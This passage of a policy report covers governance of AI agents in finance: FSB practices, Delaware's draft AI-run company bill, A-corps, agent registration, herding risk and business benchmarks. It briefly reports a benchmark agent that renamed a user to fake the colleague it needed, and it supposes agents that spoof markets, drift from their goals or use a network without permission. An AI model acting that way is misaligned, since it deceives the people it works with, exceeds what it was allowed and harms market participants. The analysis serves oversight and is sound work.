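Voluntary guidance can still have consequences. The law firm Skadden expects the draft practices to influence how supervisors work, according to its note *The FSB’s Sound Practices for Responsible AI Adoption* (2026). A British regulator trying to show that a manager had not taken reasonable steps could presumably point to well-known international advice that the manager had ignored. But a regulator could do this only after something had gone wrong, and only in a country whose law held the manager responsible.

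### How much agents decide today

Most of the agents the FSB describes in financial firms prepare decisions for people to make. In June 2026, the FSB found little evidence that anyone was using generative AI for fully autonomous trading. Firms were exploring agents that could scan the news, generate trading signals and prepare instructions.

One large international bank has an agent that looks for new patterns of fraud and proposes rules to catch them. A team of analysts reviews every rule before it takes effect. The agent has helped to write or update three quarters of the bank's rules on card fraud, and the bank credits it with contributing to a fall of more than 20% in fraud losses. At an insurer, AI drafts a preliminary assessment of an applicant in about 45 seconds, which used to take one to three days. The draft then goes to an underwriter. Firms at an earlier stage may be more cautious.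 One firm in the FSB's examples keeps its first agents away from financial accounts, customers and anything involving legal compliance.

The AI that makes decisions in finance tends to be older and narrower. Several banks use machine learning models to approve or decline credit applications, especially for credit cards and car loans. Such a model makes only one kind of decision, and cannot choose to open an account elsewhere or try another strategy.

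British figures from 2024 show a similar division. In a survey by the Bank of England and the FCA that year, 75% of firms said they were using AI. About 55% of the uses they reported involved some automated decision-making, but only 2% were fully autonomous. Almost half of the firms (46%) said they only partly understood the AI they used. The Bank and the FCA have since carried out a fourth survey, the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026). The 2024 figures are best read as a baseline from before agents were common.

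Existing duties have therefore been tested mainly in firms where people still make most of the important decisions. Even in these firms, an analyst who has accepted an agent's last 200 suggestions may not read the next one carefully. The FSB advises firms to check for reviewers who approve everything without changes, because a firm could formally meet a requirement for human approval while its agents in effect made the decisions.

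### The argument over waiting

In January 2026 the House of Commons Treasury Committee accused the Treasury, the Bank of England and the FCA of taking a "wait and see" approach to AI in finance that risked serious harm to consumers and the financial system. It wanted the FCA to explain by the end of the year how its consumer protection rules apply to AI and who in a firm is accountable when AI causes harm. It also called for stress tests built around an AI-driven market shock. The committee did not propose scrapping the existing regime.

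Sarah Breeden, the Bank's deputy governor for financial stability, who also worries about agents acting alike, has since said that the regulatory frameworks were not built for autonomous agents. The Bank relies on those frameworks, so this is a significant concession, though rules can sometimes cope with situations that nobody foresaw.

The dispute is largely about who should work out what the general duties require. If regulators leave it to firms, each can design controls for its own business, and none can defend itself by pointing to an outdated checklist. But a manager who could lose a career over an agent's mistake would want to know the standard beforehand, and without guidance it may become clear only after the first few disasters. The committee's request for guidance about senior managers seems reasonable, because such guidance would leave the duties technology-neutral and make them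 easier to follow.

### Organisations outside the rules

These duties and practices are meant for regulated firms. The online business that Skyfall AI planned to buy and hand largely to its AI would not normally need a financial licence, so it would have no senior managers in the regulatory sense, and the FSB did not write its practices for such a company. This is mostly harmless, because a badly run online shop does not threaten market stability. The gap matters when an organisation outside the rules trades on a large scale or borrows heavily, and regulators then have to rely on the banks and brokers that deal with it.

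Regulated firms have already failed to control the risk from a customer run by people. Archegos Capital Management managed one man's fortune and was exempt from most of the rules for investment firms. It used several banks to build very large positions in a few shares, and no bank could see all of them. When the shares fell in March 2021, Archegos could not pay what it owed. Credit Suisse alone lost about $5.5 billion, according to the report its board commissioned. The banks were licensed, had managers who were responsible for the risk, and knew who their customer was.

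An AI-run organisation could spread its trading in the same way, and might also trade under many company names, since companies are cheap to register. A broker can check each company that applies for an account and still not realise that the same software controls twenty others at rival brokers.

In some blockchain markets, traders exchange digital tokens directly through smart contracts. Software with its own funds can trade there without a broker, so there is no licensed intermediary to hold responsible. Regulators can still watch the businesses that convert tokens into ordinary money. Whether a collapse in one of these markets would threaten the wider financial system depends mainly on how much banks and funds have lent to the people and programs trading in it.

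## The view that AI-run organisations should have a legal form of their own

Supporters of a new legal form would let organisations that financial rules don't cover, such as an online shop run by an AI agent, register openly as AI-run companies. Each company would have an owner, some capital and a duty to keep records. Supporters agree with LoPucki that a ban on software-run companies by a single government would fail, but unlike LoPucki, they think a ban is the wrong aim.

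The law professor Daniel Gervais and the entrepreneur John Nay argued in *Science* in 2023 that AI-run organisations should have their own legal form. They thought the laws of several US states might already let an AI agent run a company with no human in charge. They preferred bringing AI agents into the legal system to trying to keep them out, because people can sue a company. They also wanted developers to build legal rules into agents and to train other agents to check compliance.

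Nay is now chief executive of Norm Ai, which sells AI for compliance work and leads the private side of a project to test the idea in Delaware. Nay and Charuni Patibanda-Sanchez, Delaware's Secretary of State, announced the project in July 2026. In *Delaware proposes testing the AIC, a new legal entity for agents*, Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez (2026) propose to "wrap AI in legal form" so that an agent's conduct can be traced and there is an entity to claim damages from. Without such a form, they expect the activity to move offshore or onto anonymous networks.

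A legal form would make AI-run organisations easier for market regulators to investigate and hold to account. A registered company has an address for legal papers, money a court can seize and logs an official can demand, whereas an investigator has nobody to contact when software trades from an anonymous account. Werbach similarly argues in *Agents, Inc* that tort, contract and agency law cannot close the accountability gap alone. These laws work only if somebody can identify who was responsible, trace what caused the harm and find money to pay for it.

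The difficulty is that registration would be voluntary. An ordinary LLC already protects its owner from the company's debts and, on Bayern's reading, can already act on decisions made by software. An artificial intelligence company, or AIC, would add clear permission for an AI agent to manage the business and possible exemptions from some of Delaware's rules. Someone planning to manipulate a market would gain little from either and would have to keep a signed log of everything the agent did. The form would probably attract the less troublesome operators unless banks and brokers required it.

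### What Delaware would test

The proposal is a draft bill for the Delaware House of Representatives, *An Act to Amend Title 6 of the Delaware Code* (2026), dated 2 June. It would create the new kind of company and a sandbox for testing it.

| Subject | Main rule in the draft |
|---|---|
| Manager | An AI agent runs the business without routine human supervision. If the company loses its agent, the owner takes over and must appoint another within 30 days. |
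| Owner | The company has exactly one owner, called the member, and names it on a public certificate. One AIC cannot own another. |
| Purpose | The company may do any lawful business except banking, within a statement of purpose that it files. |
| Capital | The member puts in enough cash at the start and adds more when necessary. The Secretary of State sets the minimum. |
| Activity log | The agent documents every action in a signed record. The member keeps business records, including the agent's inputs and outputs, for at least two years after its test ends. |
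| Member's protection | The member does not owe the company's debts. It loses protection if it uses the company for fraud or wilful lawbreaking, or allows business that it knew or should have known was outside the stated purpose. |
| Admission | A committee with ten voting members decides. They include the Secretary of State, the Attorney General, the Chief Justice and the chair of the state's AI Commission. |
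| Exemptions | The committee can waive state rules at an applicant's request, but only if the agency that enforces each rule agrees. Criminal and consumer protection laws still apply. |
| Disclosure | Before dealing with anyone, the company reveals who its member is, that Delaware does not endorse it, when the test ends and where to complain. |
| Suspension | The Secretary of State can suspend a participant immediately and order its company to dissolve, on reasonable grounds to suspect a violation. |
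| Dissolution | The company dissolves if it has no member. A court can also dissolve it at the request of a creditor, the Secretary of State or the Attorney General. |
| Time limit | Each test lasts up to 24 months, and the whole programme lasts 30 months. |

These rules exclude the zero-member LLC. They also require the public certificate to name the owner, which Delaware does not require of ordinary LLCs. But although the draft's company rules allow an individual to be the member, its sandbox rules admit only organisations. Every AIC in the test would therefore belong to another company, whose own owners might not appear on any public register.

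The applicant must name a human contact and disclose the criminal and regulatory records of its key staff. The committee could also ask who the beneficial owners are, and a careful committee presumably would, but the draft does not require it to. The draft also does not stop software from controlling the LLC that owns an AIC, which would recreate the problem in the owning company.

The definitions may also prevent individuals from dealing with an AIC. A participant can test its agent only with "counterparties", a term that covers organisations but not human beings. This would confine most direct losses to businesses. The restriction may be accidental, however, because the draft also includes instructions for counterparties on where to take consumer complaints.

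### What an AIC could do in a market

Although the draft excludes banking, an AIC could lend, or trade shares and derivatives, if the committee approved the plan. The Delaware provision that the draft cites covers taking deposits and issuing notes that circulate as money, and it states that lending is not banking. Federal securities and derivatives law would still apply, because a Delaware committee can waive only Delaware's rules.

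The disclosure rule works best when two businesses negotiate directly. On an exchange, buyers and sellers usually do not know who is on the other side, so an AIC could warn its broker but not everyone it traded with. Those other traders would take part in the test without knowing it.

The draft does address the problem of intent, by having courts presume that an agent meant to do whatever it did and to cause the consequences that a prudent person could foresee. In the Upper Tribunal's example, an honest and a dishonest seller each make a £10 offer. If both sellers were AICs, a court could presume that both intended any foreseeable fall in the price, and the honest one would have to use its logs to show that it had really wanted to sell. This would help an investigator, but courts applying federal or British rules on manipulation would not have to adopt Delaware's presumption.

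An AIC has power to act only within its statement of purpose, and the draft bill treats outsiders as knowing what that statement contains. A bank, for example, might make a derivatives contract with an AIC and later discover that the contract was outside the company's purpose and perhaps unenforceable. Banks in Britain had a similar problem in 1991, when the House of Lords ruled that local councils had no power to enter into interest-rate swaps, which made the contracts void. Delaware's corporation statute largely prevents this, and legislators could copy the relevant provision into the AIC bill.

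A legal newsletter, The Innovation Attorney, objects more generally that the duties to hold capital, keep a log and warn counterparties do not determine whether a particular contract binds the company. The draft partly answers this by making the AI manager the company's legal agent. Courts could then apply ordinary agency law, under which a company must honour a contract if its own conduct led the other side to reasonably believe that the agent had authority.

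### How far the owner is protected

Under the draft, if an AIC with $500,000 loses a lawsuit for $2 million, the debt belongs to the company alone. However, the member must also keep the company "adequately capitalized", which means its assets must exceed its liabilities by at least the minimum capital, and a creditor can enforce that duty. Read literally, this duty could let the winner of the lawsuit make the member supply the missing $1.5 million plus the minimum capital, which is the outcome limited liability exists to prevent.

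A court would have to decide which rule prevails. The principal drafter, the corporate lawyer John Mark Zeberkiewicz, told the news outlet Spotlight Delaware in June 2026 that the liability protection is like that of any LLC, so the drafters probably did not intend an unlimited duty to add money. If legislators settle the question in the member's favour, victims will depend heavily on the minimum capital, which the draft does not specify.

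A member who lets the company's capital run down loses a defence against one kind of claim, that the company was merely the member's instrument or agent. The claimant would still have to prove that claim, and the member does not automatically become liable for everything.

### The reaction to the draft

No AIC exists yet. Delaware's legislature passed a resolution on the sandbox in July 2025, which Delaware News, the state's news service, presented as a way to test AI agents in corporate governance. By December a subcommittee was refining ideas from a group that the Secretary of State had formed (Delaware Artificial Intelligence Commission, 2025). As of 19 November 2026, nobody had introduced the bill in the legislature (Quinn, 2026). Spotlight Delaware expects it to be introduced in 2027. The bill would need a three-fifths vote in each chamber because it imposes a tax.

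Supporters say the state cannot wait. Patrick Callahan, who chairs the committee that studied the idea, pointed out that the investment bank Morgan Stanley was already giving AI agents access to stock trading platforms. This shows that agents are reaching the markets, but it is weak evidence that they need a new kind of company, because Morgan Stanley already has a licence, capital and managers who answer to regulators. An AI-run trader that had none of these would be stronger evidence.

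The strongest political challenge to Delaware's project so far has come from James Comer, the Republican chairman of the US House Oversight Committee. On 26 October he wrote to the state's governor, Matt Meyer, to ask for documents about safety assessments and the industry's part in the project. According to TechSpot's *Congress is questioning Delaware's plan to let AI agents run companies* (2026), Comer warned that an AI manager could protect owners and investors from liability for harm, and that his inquiry could lead to federal limits on state AI projects. Meyer's office said it was reviewing the letter.

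Delaware's current approach would give an AIC's owner roughly the liability protection that company owners already have. Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez add that the protection applies only inside the sandbox and to participants who follow the rules. Andrew Baker, a law professor at Berkeley, told the Financial Times that the protection seemed too generous and that its supporters had not justified it well enough.

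Baker's criticism has merit because ordinary companies have human managers. A manager who commits fraud is personally liable, even when the owners are not, and may go to prison. An AIC's manager is software with no money of its own, so giving the owner the same protection leaves victims with fewer people to pursue, unless they can show that the member or the agent's developer was at fault.

Records that participants submit to the state would be exempt from its freedom of information law, as Quinn points out, although supporters also promise a test "in daylight". Decisions to admit or suspend a company would not be subject to the usual judicial review of state agencies. The committee must publish a final report within six months of the last test ending, but interim reports are optional.

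This secrecy matters less for market regulators than for everyone else, because Delaware's officials could share the records with federal agencies and with foreign regulators that supervise a participant. Lenders and researchers would have to wait. If an agent caused a loss in the third month of a test, other firms using similar agents might not hear of it for two years. Publishing incident reports with business secrets removed would address much of this objection.

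Stan (2026), in *Delaware AIC*, points to a conflict of interest, because the official who would run the programme announced it with the head of the firm building it. The Secretary of State would also chair the committee, appoint two of its ten voting members and recommend which applicants to admit. The state would gain revenue too, since each AIC would pay $1,000 a year. Company taxes and fees already supply about a third of Delaware's revenue, Spotlight Delaware reports. Patibanda-Sanchez told the AI Commission that a new kind of company would be "a huge benefit to our state's revenues". LoPucki thought this incentive would stop states from restricting companies run by software, but other agencies could still refuse to waive their own rules.

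Other governments may offer looser terms. Argentina's president, Javier Milei, has proposed a "non-human corporation" that would need no human owner or director, according to Mentat's *The human-optional corporation*. Delaware's requirement for an owner with capital would then be one of the stricter options.

### The A-corp, and how to tell agents apart

In an AIC, the law treats one AI agent as the manager. But an agent may consist of many copies and several models, and it may be hard to tell where one agent ends and another begins. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) illustrates this with a story set in 2030. A person asks an AI assistant to improve a slow internet connection. The assistant makes 17 copies of itself, consults another company's model and sends cheap agents to survey nearby networks. Three months later the FBI arrives, because one of the AIs used a defence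 contractor's network without permission. The cheap agents no longer exist, and none of the other systems accepts responsibility.

The article distinguishes between "thin" and "thick" identity. Thin identity means knowing which human is behind an action, much like the rule that banks must know their customers, and it would let the law hold users and developers responsible. Thick identity means being able to tell one AI agent from another, as a lasting unit with consistent goals.

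Arbel and colleagues think the second question matters because agents will do harmful things that no human ordered or could have prevented. The prospect of losing resources might make an agent behave better, but only if the law could take them from the agent responsible for the harm. This argument requires only that agents pursue goals and respond to penalties, not that they be conscious.

The proposed solution is the algorithmic corporation, or A-corp, which humans own and AIs run. It can hold property, make contracts and go to court. Its actions have legal effect only if they carry a digital certificate unique to that A-corp. The human owner gives the certificate to an AI manager, which can give other AIs narrower permissions, such as permission to buy computing time but not to borrow money.

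The certificate answers the question about humans fairly directly, because it leads to the A-corp, which has identifiable owners. The answer to the other question is more ambitious. An AI needs money and computing power to pursue any goal, and the A-corp would hold both, so the manager would have reason to share control only with AIs that had the same goals, and to check on them. A-corps whose managers chose badly would waste their resources and fail. Over time, the survivors would each behave like a single agent, whatever mixture of models and copies they contained.

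This is a prediction about the long run, and it relies on failure to remove badly run A-corps. That may be tolerable among online shops. In a financial market, a failing A-corp with large borrowings could pass its losses to lenders, so regulators would want to check its controls before it failed. The incentives would also work only if A-corps survived long enough and put enough weight on staying in business, which an agent set up to make one large profit and pass it to its owner might not do.

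### One harmful trade

Suppose an A-corp holds $2 million in cash. Its owner, a retired dentist, set it up and rarely checks on it. The AI manager authorises a trading agent to buy and sell bond futures. The agent learns to spoof, as the traders at Mizuho International did, and other traders lose $3 million.

The orders carried the A-corp's certificate, so nobody has to work out which copy of which model placed them. The A-corp made the trades and owes the damages. A court can take its $2 million, which leaves it unable to pay for the computing its AIs need. Under the article's theory, the manager should have foreseen this danger and given the trading agent tighter limits.

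That leaves $1 million unpaid. The dentist could be responsible for it if reasonable care would have prevented the harm, for example if the exchange had sent two warnings and the dentist had ignored both. Otherwise the other traders bear the loss, unless they have a claim against the developer or the broker. Any fine would come out of the same $2 million. Under Delaware's draft, the victims could at least try to enforce the member's duty to add capital.

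If the agent instead trades without the certificate, the A-corp has legally done nothing, and the broker that accepted the orders cannot identify its customer. Brokers would have good reason to reject such orders, but less careful businesses might accept them. Arbel and colleagues expect voluntary adoption to be insufficient and discuss legal mandates, under which AIs would need an A-corp to do business.

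### Registering the agents themselves

The certificate identifies an individual A-corp, but the same AI could manage fifty of them. Delaware's draft has a similar gap, because an AIC's public certificate shows only that an AI agent is in charge. The private operating agreement must summarise the agent's structure, abilities and training, but the member can change the agent without revising the agreement as long as the summary remains correct. To find out how many AICs ran on the same model, a supervisor would have to request their records.

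Gillian Hadfield proposes registering AI agents, an idea she discusses with Koh. Registration would link each agent to an accountable person or firm. The register could also record the model each agent ran on, so that investigators could follow one agent through several companies. If an agent broke the rules, an authority could cancel its registration, and banks or brokers that checked the register would stop dealing with it.

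Enforcing this would be harder than registering companies. A company rarely changes its name and exists until someone dissolves it, while an agent can make a thousand copies of itself and delete them the same day. A register would need a rule about when a copy or an updated model counts as a new agent. Counting every copy would make the register unmanageable, but counting none would let a shopping assistant and a high-risk trading agent built on the same model share an entry. Registering each deployment, meaning a model together with its instructions, permissions and responsible owner, seems the most workable compromise.

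Somebody would also have to check that registered agents behaved properly. Hadfield and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, proposed in 2019 that governments create a market in regulation, in which licensed private companies would do much of this work. It would operate in four steps:

1. The government decides what result it wants, such as a maximum rate of accidents.
2. It licenses private regulators that can show their methods achieve that result.
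3. Every company covered by the rules must buy the services of one of these regulators and obey its requirements.
4. The government audits the private regulators and withdraws the licences of those that fail.

Hadfield and Clark argue that governments lack the expertise and speed to write detailed rules for AI. Private regulators could hire specialists, develop their own monitoring software and compete to meet the government's target at a lower cost. A private regulator for AI-run traders might read their logs continuously, which few public authorities could afford to do. A 2025 California bill borrowed part of the idea. Under it, state-approved private bodies would certify AI developers, who would gain some protection from lawsuits in return.

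Companies could choose the most lenient private regulator. Before the 2008 financial crisis, credit rating agencies depended on fees from the issuers of the securities they rated, and they gave high ratings to many mortgage securities that later failed. Hadfield and Clark rely on the government to prevent this by testing regulators' results and revoking licences. That could work for harms that happen often, such as unauthorised payments, because an auditor can count them. It would work less well for market stability because crashes are rare, and a lax regulator could have an excellent record for ten years before a crash exposed a risk it had missed.

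### Laws that deny AI personhood

At least three American states have moved in what looks like the opposite direction, passing laws that deny AI legal personhood. Idaho's 2022 law and Utah's 2024 law also cover animals and natural features. In 2023, North Dakota excluded AI from its legal definition of a person. Supporters of such laws share Comer's concern about liability.

As with Bayern's method, an AIC or an A-corp would probably fall outside these laws, because the legal person is the company. Delaware's draft is slightly less clear-cut, because its definition of "person" includes an AI agent where the word refers to an AIC's manager. This seems to be a drafting convenience and gives the agent no property or rights of its own, but opponents could easily cite it.

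A Delaware law that took effect in April 2026 prevents AI agents from holding licences as nurses or physicians, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster. The state can therefore let an agent manage a business while reserving particular jobs for people, and a legislature could likewise reserve the senior posts in a bank or an exchange.

A bill introduced in Ohio in 2025 would be a more serious obstacle. It would deny AI systems personhood and bar them from owning property or serving as a company's director, officer or manager. The ban on AI managers conflicts with the AIC, which is defined by having one. Even so, the internal affairs doctrine might require an Ohio court to accept the management of a company formed in Delaware.

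## The view that the danger lies in many AI agents acting alike

A market could crash if the agents running many AI-run companies all decided to sell on the same afternoon. This could happen even if Delaware's scheme worked perfectly and every such company had a named owner, enough capital and a complete log. Each sale would be legal, and the logs would only later show who had sold. Allen called this "correlation by algorithm", and central banks now share the concern.

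Supervisors mostly look at one firm at a time. They can check that a bank has enough capital and has tested its trading agent properly. But the bank has no access to its rivals' agents, so it cannot test how its own will behave alongside them. A senior manager could therefore take every reasonable step and still have an agent that makes a crash worse.

### Selling points

Similarity among agents can matter a great deal. Suppose an asset's price falls 2% on bad news. A hundred AI agents hold the asset, and each will sell once, lowering the price by another 0.1% of its starting level. If they all sell when the fall reaches 2%, their sales add 10 percentage points, and the total fall is 12%.

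Now suppose their selling thresholds are 0.2 percentage points apart, so that the first agent sells after a 2% fall, the next after a 2.2% fall, and so on. The first sale takes the fall to 2.1%, which is too small to trigger the second sale, so the fall stops there.

A little variety may not be enough to prevent a chain of sales. If the agents' selling points are only 0.1 percentage points apart, each sale triggers the next and the market still falls 12%. A chain can also start when only some of the agents are alike. If 20 of them sell at a 2% fall and the other 80 have selling points 0.2 percentage points apart, starting at 2.2%, the first 20 sales take the fall to 4%. That triggers ten more agents, whose sales trigger others.

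| When the agents sell | How many sell | Total fall |
|---|---|---|
| All at a 2% fall | 100 | 12% |
| 0.1 points apart, starting at 2% | 100 | 12% |
| 20 at 2%, the rest 0.2 points apart, starting at 2.2% | 39 | 5.9% |
| 0.2 points apart, starting at 2% | 1 | 2.1% |

Selling after a 2% fall is a cautious rule for any one firm because it limits losses. A supervisor who looked only at that firm would have little reason to object.

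In the example, all the agents are the same size and nobody buys. In a real market, bargain hunters would normally stop the fall well short of 12%. The example also leaves out things that would make the fall worse. A sale tends to move the price more when a market is already falling, and investors who have borrowed may have to sell repeatedly to repay their lenders. The agents also follow fixed rules, while a capable AI agent might try to guess what the others are about to do.

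### Run or stay

Danielsson and Uthemann (2024), in *Artificial intelligence and financial crises*, treat this guessing as a game. After a shock, each financial institution either stays, holding its assets and continuing to provide money to the market, or runs, selling its assets and pulling its money out. Running becomes more attractive as more institutions run, which economists call strategic complementarity.

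As a hypothetical example, two funds each hold bonds worth $100 million. If neither sells, each keeps the full value. If only one sells, it gets $95 million and the other is left with $85 million. If both sell, each gets $90 million. A fund that expects the other to hold should hold too, but a fund that thinks the other is more likely than not to sell should sell. This is true even if the bonds are sound.

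Danielsson and Uthemann argue that AI worsens existing weaknesses, namely heavy borrowing, cash shortages and uncertainty about who is exposed to what. AI systems process information better than people do, and those trained on the same data may reach the same conclusion at the same time. If both funds in the example use one model and feed it the same news, they will probably both stay or both run. Danielsson and Uthemann call the wider problem a "risk monoculture". They also expect AI systems to act so quickly that a crisis could develop within minutes or hours.

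The same qualities could make ordinary days calmer, because agents that agree a shock is minor will all stay in the market. Danielsson and Uthemann therefore expect fewer small disturbances but worse extremes. This makes the theory hard to test, because several quiet years in an AI-driven market could mean either that the market is safe or that danger is building. Supervisors can use the model to understand how AI could worsen a crisis, but not to estimate how likely a crisis is.

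### How similar would the agents be?

British firms already depend on a few technology suppliers. In the 2026 survey by the Bank of England and the FCA, third parties supplied 53% of the AI systems firms considered most important, and three suppliers accounted for 79% of the cloud and computing relationships firms reported. Only 24% of firms said they understood these outside systems in depth. The figures appear in 凤凰网's *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026), a Chinese news article based on a Financial Times report.

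These numbers are better evidence that many firms could lose service at once than that their agents would act alike. If a cloud supplier fails, all its customers may lose service together, whatever their agents were doing. But two firms can rent computers from the same supplier and run completely different models on them.

Using different models might not be enough either. Michael Barr, a governor of the US Federal Reserve, warned in November about traders who rely on a small group of models trained on overlapping data, according to EconoTimes' *Fed Warns AI Agents Could Speed Bank Runs* (2026). Two developers that trained their models on much the same books, news and market history could produce agents with the same blind spots. A supervisor could start with a list of suppliers, but would have to compare what the agents do under stress to find out whether they share those blind spots.

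### What the Bank of England is studying

Jonathan Hall, an external member of the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee (FPC), which watches for threats to the whole financial system, warned in May 2024 that "deep trading agents" might collude or amplify shocks. Global Trading's *Monsters in the deep?* reported that he also said heads of trading would be held responsible if anything went wrong. In October 2025, he still saw no systemic risk from AI in financial markets.

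Breeden (2026) said in *Agents of change*, a speech at the European Central Bank's forum in Sintra on 30 June, that AI agents could amplify volatility when markets are under stress if they respond in similar ways to the same prompts or triggers. Breeden thought this more likely if the agents' objectives drifted away from their original goals or from those of public policy. For example, an agent told to protect a portfolio from large losses might come to pursue selling before others do as its main goal. One firm could perhaps absorb the effects of this, but if hundreds of agents built on the same model drifted in the same direction, their errors would not cancel out.

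Breeden concluded that regulators should ask whether the financial system can "observe and contain" the agents' behaviour, as well as whether each firm uses its models well. Firms can answer much of the question about their own models, but only someone who can see many firms at once can answer the one about the system. Breeden also thought that keeping a human in the loop for every agent action was probably unrealistic, and suggested that more sophisticated governance may be needed.

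The Bank is experimenting with simulations, together with the Bundesbank and the Bank for International Settlements, to learn which features of an agent's design lead to herding. Breeden said this work could also explore three kinds of protection:

- **Stronger markets.** The researchers could examine whether markets that use AI agents are resilient enough to cope with them.
- **Different goals.** Developers might build public policy objectives into what an agent tries to achieve, for example by giving it a reason not to sell heavily into a falling market.
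- **A market-wide stop.** Authorities might need something like a circuit breaker or kill switch to limit or halt trading if faulty AI models caused a meltdown.

Changing the agents' goals is the most original of these ideas and probably the hardest to implement. An agent that held back in a crisis could lose money to rivals that did not, so few firms would make the change voluntarily. If regulators required it, they would have to avoid giving every agent the same new trigger. For instance, a rule that agents must stop selling after a 5% fall might encourage them all to sell after a 4% fall.

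Danielsson and Uthemann propose that supervisors build their own AI systems, connect them directly to those of financial firms and keep a register of the AI in use. They also propose that central banks set up lending facilities that start automatically in a crisis, because the market might collapse before a committee could meet. However, AI agents could learn when the money would arrive and take bigger risks beforehand. Supervisors would also have to choose their technology carefully. The ECB's *Financial Stability Review* (2026) lists public authorities among those exposed to a small group of outside providers, and a central bank that used the same model as the traders could easily miss the same warning signs as they did.

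In the Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026), published on 26 November, the FPC said that recent incidents had shown how hard it is to align and control both individual agents and the "multi-agent dynamics" that arise when they interact. It also said that more sophisticated agents and open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, were making cyber and operational risks a more prominent threat to financial stability, and that shared technologies and providers were tying financial firms more closely together.

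Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026) reports that the committee thought widespread use of agents could speed up movements of deposits and investments, even if every agent worked as intended. The committee also judged that firms still made only limited use of agents in the functions that matter most to the financial system, and called for safeguards to develop as agents gain more authority.

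The survey supports that judgment. Business Quarter reports that 80% of the firms that completed it in full used agents to support decisions people controlled, but only 2% used agents with broad autonomy. Fewer than a tenth expected agents to execute trades within the next year. 凤凰网 names JPMorgan Chase, Goldman Sachs, Citadel and Bridgewater among the firms that do not let AI decide trades. Only about 100 firms completed the full survey, so the percentages are rough, but a crash caused by autonomous AI agents at large regulated firms is a future danger rather than a present one.

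### People herd too

Sceptics can point out that people have caused this kind of trouble for centuries. By September 2022, many British pension funds, managed by people known to regulators, had adopted similar borrowing strategies built around government bonds. When bond prices fell, the funds had to raise cash and sold the same bonds, which pushed prices down further. The Bank of England bought £19.3 billion of bonds to stop the spiral.

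The Bank's November report describes a milder case. Hedge funds have borrowed heavily to follow similar strategies in several countries' government bond markets, and their selling seems to have contributed to a rise in French borrowing costs. Other markets were not much affected.

These cases show that herding is a real danger but does not require AI. The added danger from AI agents depends on whether they would be more alike than the people they replaced, and they might not be. Human traders already read the same news and often use similar risk models, while two agents built on the same model can have opposite instructions. For example, a pension fund could tell its agent to buy when prices look low, while a heavily indebted fund could tell its agent to cut losses early.

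Agents that differ in this way could steady a market. In the example of the 100 agents, suppose that 50 sell at a 2% fall, the other 50 buy once the fall reaches 3%, and each purchase raises the price by 0.1 percentage points. If sellers and buyers take turns from then on, the price falls no further than 3%. But if every seller acts before any buyer, the price falls 7% before recovering. The differences between agents therefore steady the market only if the buyers act quickly enough and have money to spend.

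Barr made a similar argument about bank runs, warning that even legitimate agents acting for ordinary customers could speed up a run and overwhelm traditional safeguards (Reuters, *Fed’s Barr warns on AI risks to financial system*, 2026). *AI agent bank runs possible but unlikely, experts say* (Crosman, 2026) gives two reasons why agents are unlikely to cause bank runs soon: technical hurdles, and the fact that depositors often leave their money where it is. Some institutions also restrict outside agents' access to customer accounts.

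The reply is persuasive about the present, but it relies on firms choosing to be different. It is less reassuring about a market in which many firms use the default settings of a popular trading agent, because no single firm has much reason to pay for variety that mostly benefits others.

### Nobody to telephone

Most of this argument is about agents inside banks and funds, which still have managers. An AI-run organisation would make the problem harder to handle, partly because central banks do a lot of their crisis management by talking to people. Hall told MPs in October 2025 that if the Bank saw a problem with AI in markets, it would tend to raise it first with the firms involved and then with regulators (Commons, *BOE Currently Sees No Systemic AI Risk*). Danielsson and Uthemann also note that supervisors rely heavily on conversations with staff.

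Regulators can achieve some things through conversation that they cannot achieve through rules. In 1998, when the hedge fund Long-Term Capital Management was close to collapse, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York brought its main creditors together. Fourteen of them put in about $3.6 billion to avoid all having to sell the same assets at once. Nobody had the power to order them to do this, but they agreed because they understood that pulling out would hurt them all and each could see that the others were staying.

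A central bank trying to contact an AI-run organisation might reach only an owner who had never made a trade. Delaware's draft requires each applicant to name a human contact, which would help, but that person might not know why the agent was selling or whether it was safe to stop it. An agent could in principle be easier to reach than a manager, since it could reply within seconds at any hour. It would need a reason to cooperate, and a secure way to recognise the central bank so that a criminal could not impersonate the bank and order the agent to stop trading.

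AI-run organisations might also be more alike than banks. A large bank can afford to adapt a model to its own business, but the founder of a small AI-run company would more likely buy a ready-made agent and leave the settings alone. A thousand such companies could have different owners but, in effect, all sell at the same point. Banks also couldn't rely much on depositors being slow to move their money, because an agent that manages a company's cash would have no reason to leave it in a bank that looked weak.

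The Bank would also miss many of these organisations. Its survey covers regulated firms, as would exercises in which supervisors ask firms how they would respond to a shock, so an unregulated AI-run trader would take part in neither.

A hundred small AI-run companies with $1 million each could sell everything they owned without noticeably moving the price of government bonds. If each had borrowed twenty times that amount, they would owe $2 billion in total and, as with Archegos, each lender might see only a small part of it. A supervisor could trace the loans to one model only if the lenders had asked their customers which model they were using.

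## Whether AI agents can run a business and keep to market rules

Before knowingly lending an AI-run company twenty times its capital, a lender would want some reason to think the company could make money, and in 2024 there was little. That year, researchers at Carnegie Mellon University built a simulated software company and gave AI agents 175 office tasks in areas such as programming, finance and administration. The best agent finished 24% of them (Xu et al., *TheAgentCompany*, 2024). One agent could not find the colleague it needed on the company's chat system, so it renamed another user after that colleague.

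Researchers have since moved from single tasks to whole businesses, and then from simulated customers to real ones.

### A simulated year

The best-known test is Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, in which an AI agent runs a simulated vending machine in San Francisco for a year. The agent starts with $500 and is told to finish with as much money as possible. It finds suppliers online, orders by email, sets prices and pays $2 a day for the site. If it fails to pay for more than ten days in a row, the test ends early. Some suppliers overcharge or switch the goods, others go out of business, and customers can demand refunds at any time. A full year takes between 3,000 and 6,000 messages, so an agent that loses track of its plans will do badly.

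The best agents now make a good profit. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (September 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ended the year with $15,515 on average and the cheaper GPT-6 Sol with $14,428. xAI's Grok models went from $35 with version 4.3 to $10,537 with version 4.7. The most successful agents keep working at the same rate all year and get good prices by haggling or finding other suppliers. Even so, the best agent makes about a quarter of what a strong human strategy could make, which Andon Labs estimates at about $63,000 (cited in Epoch AI's description of the test).

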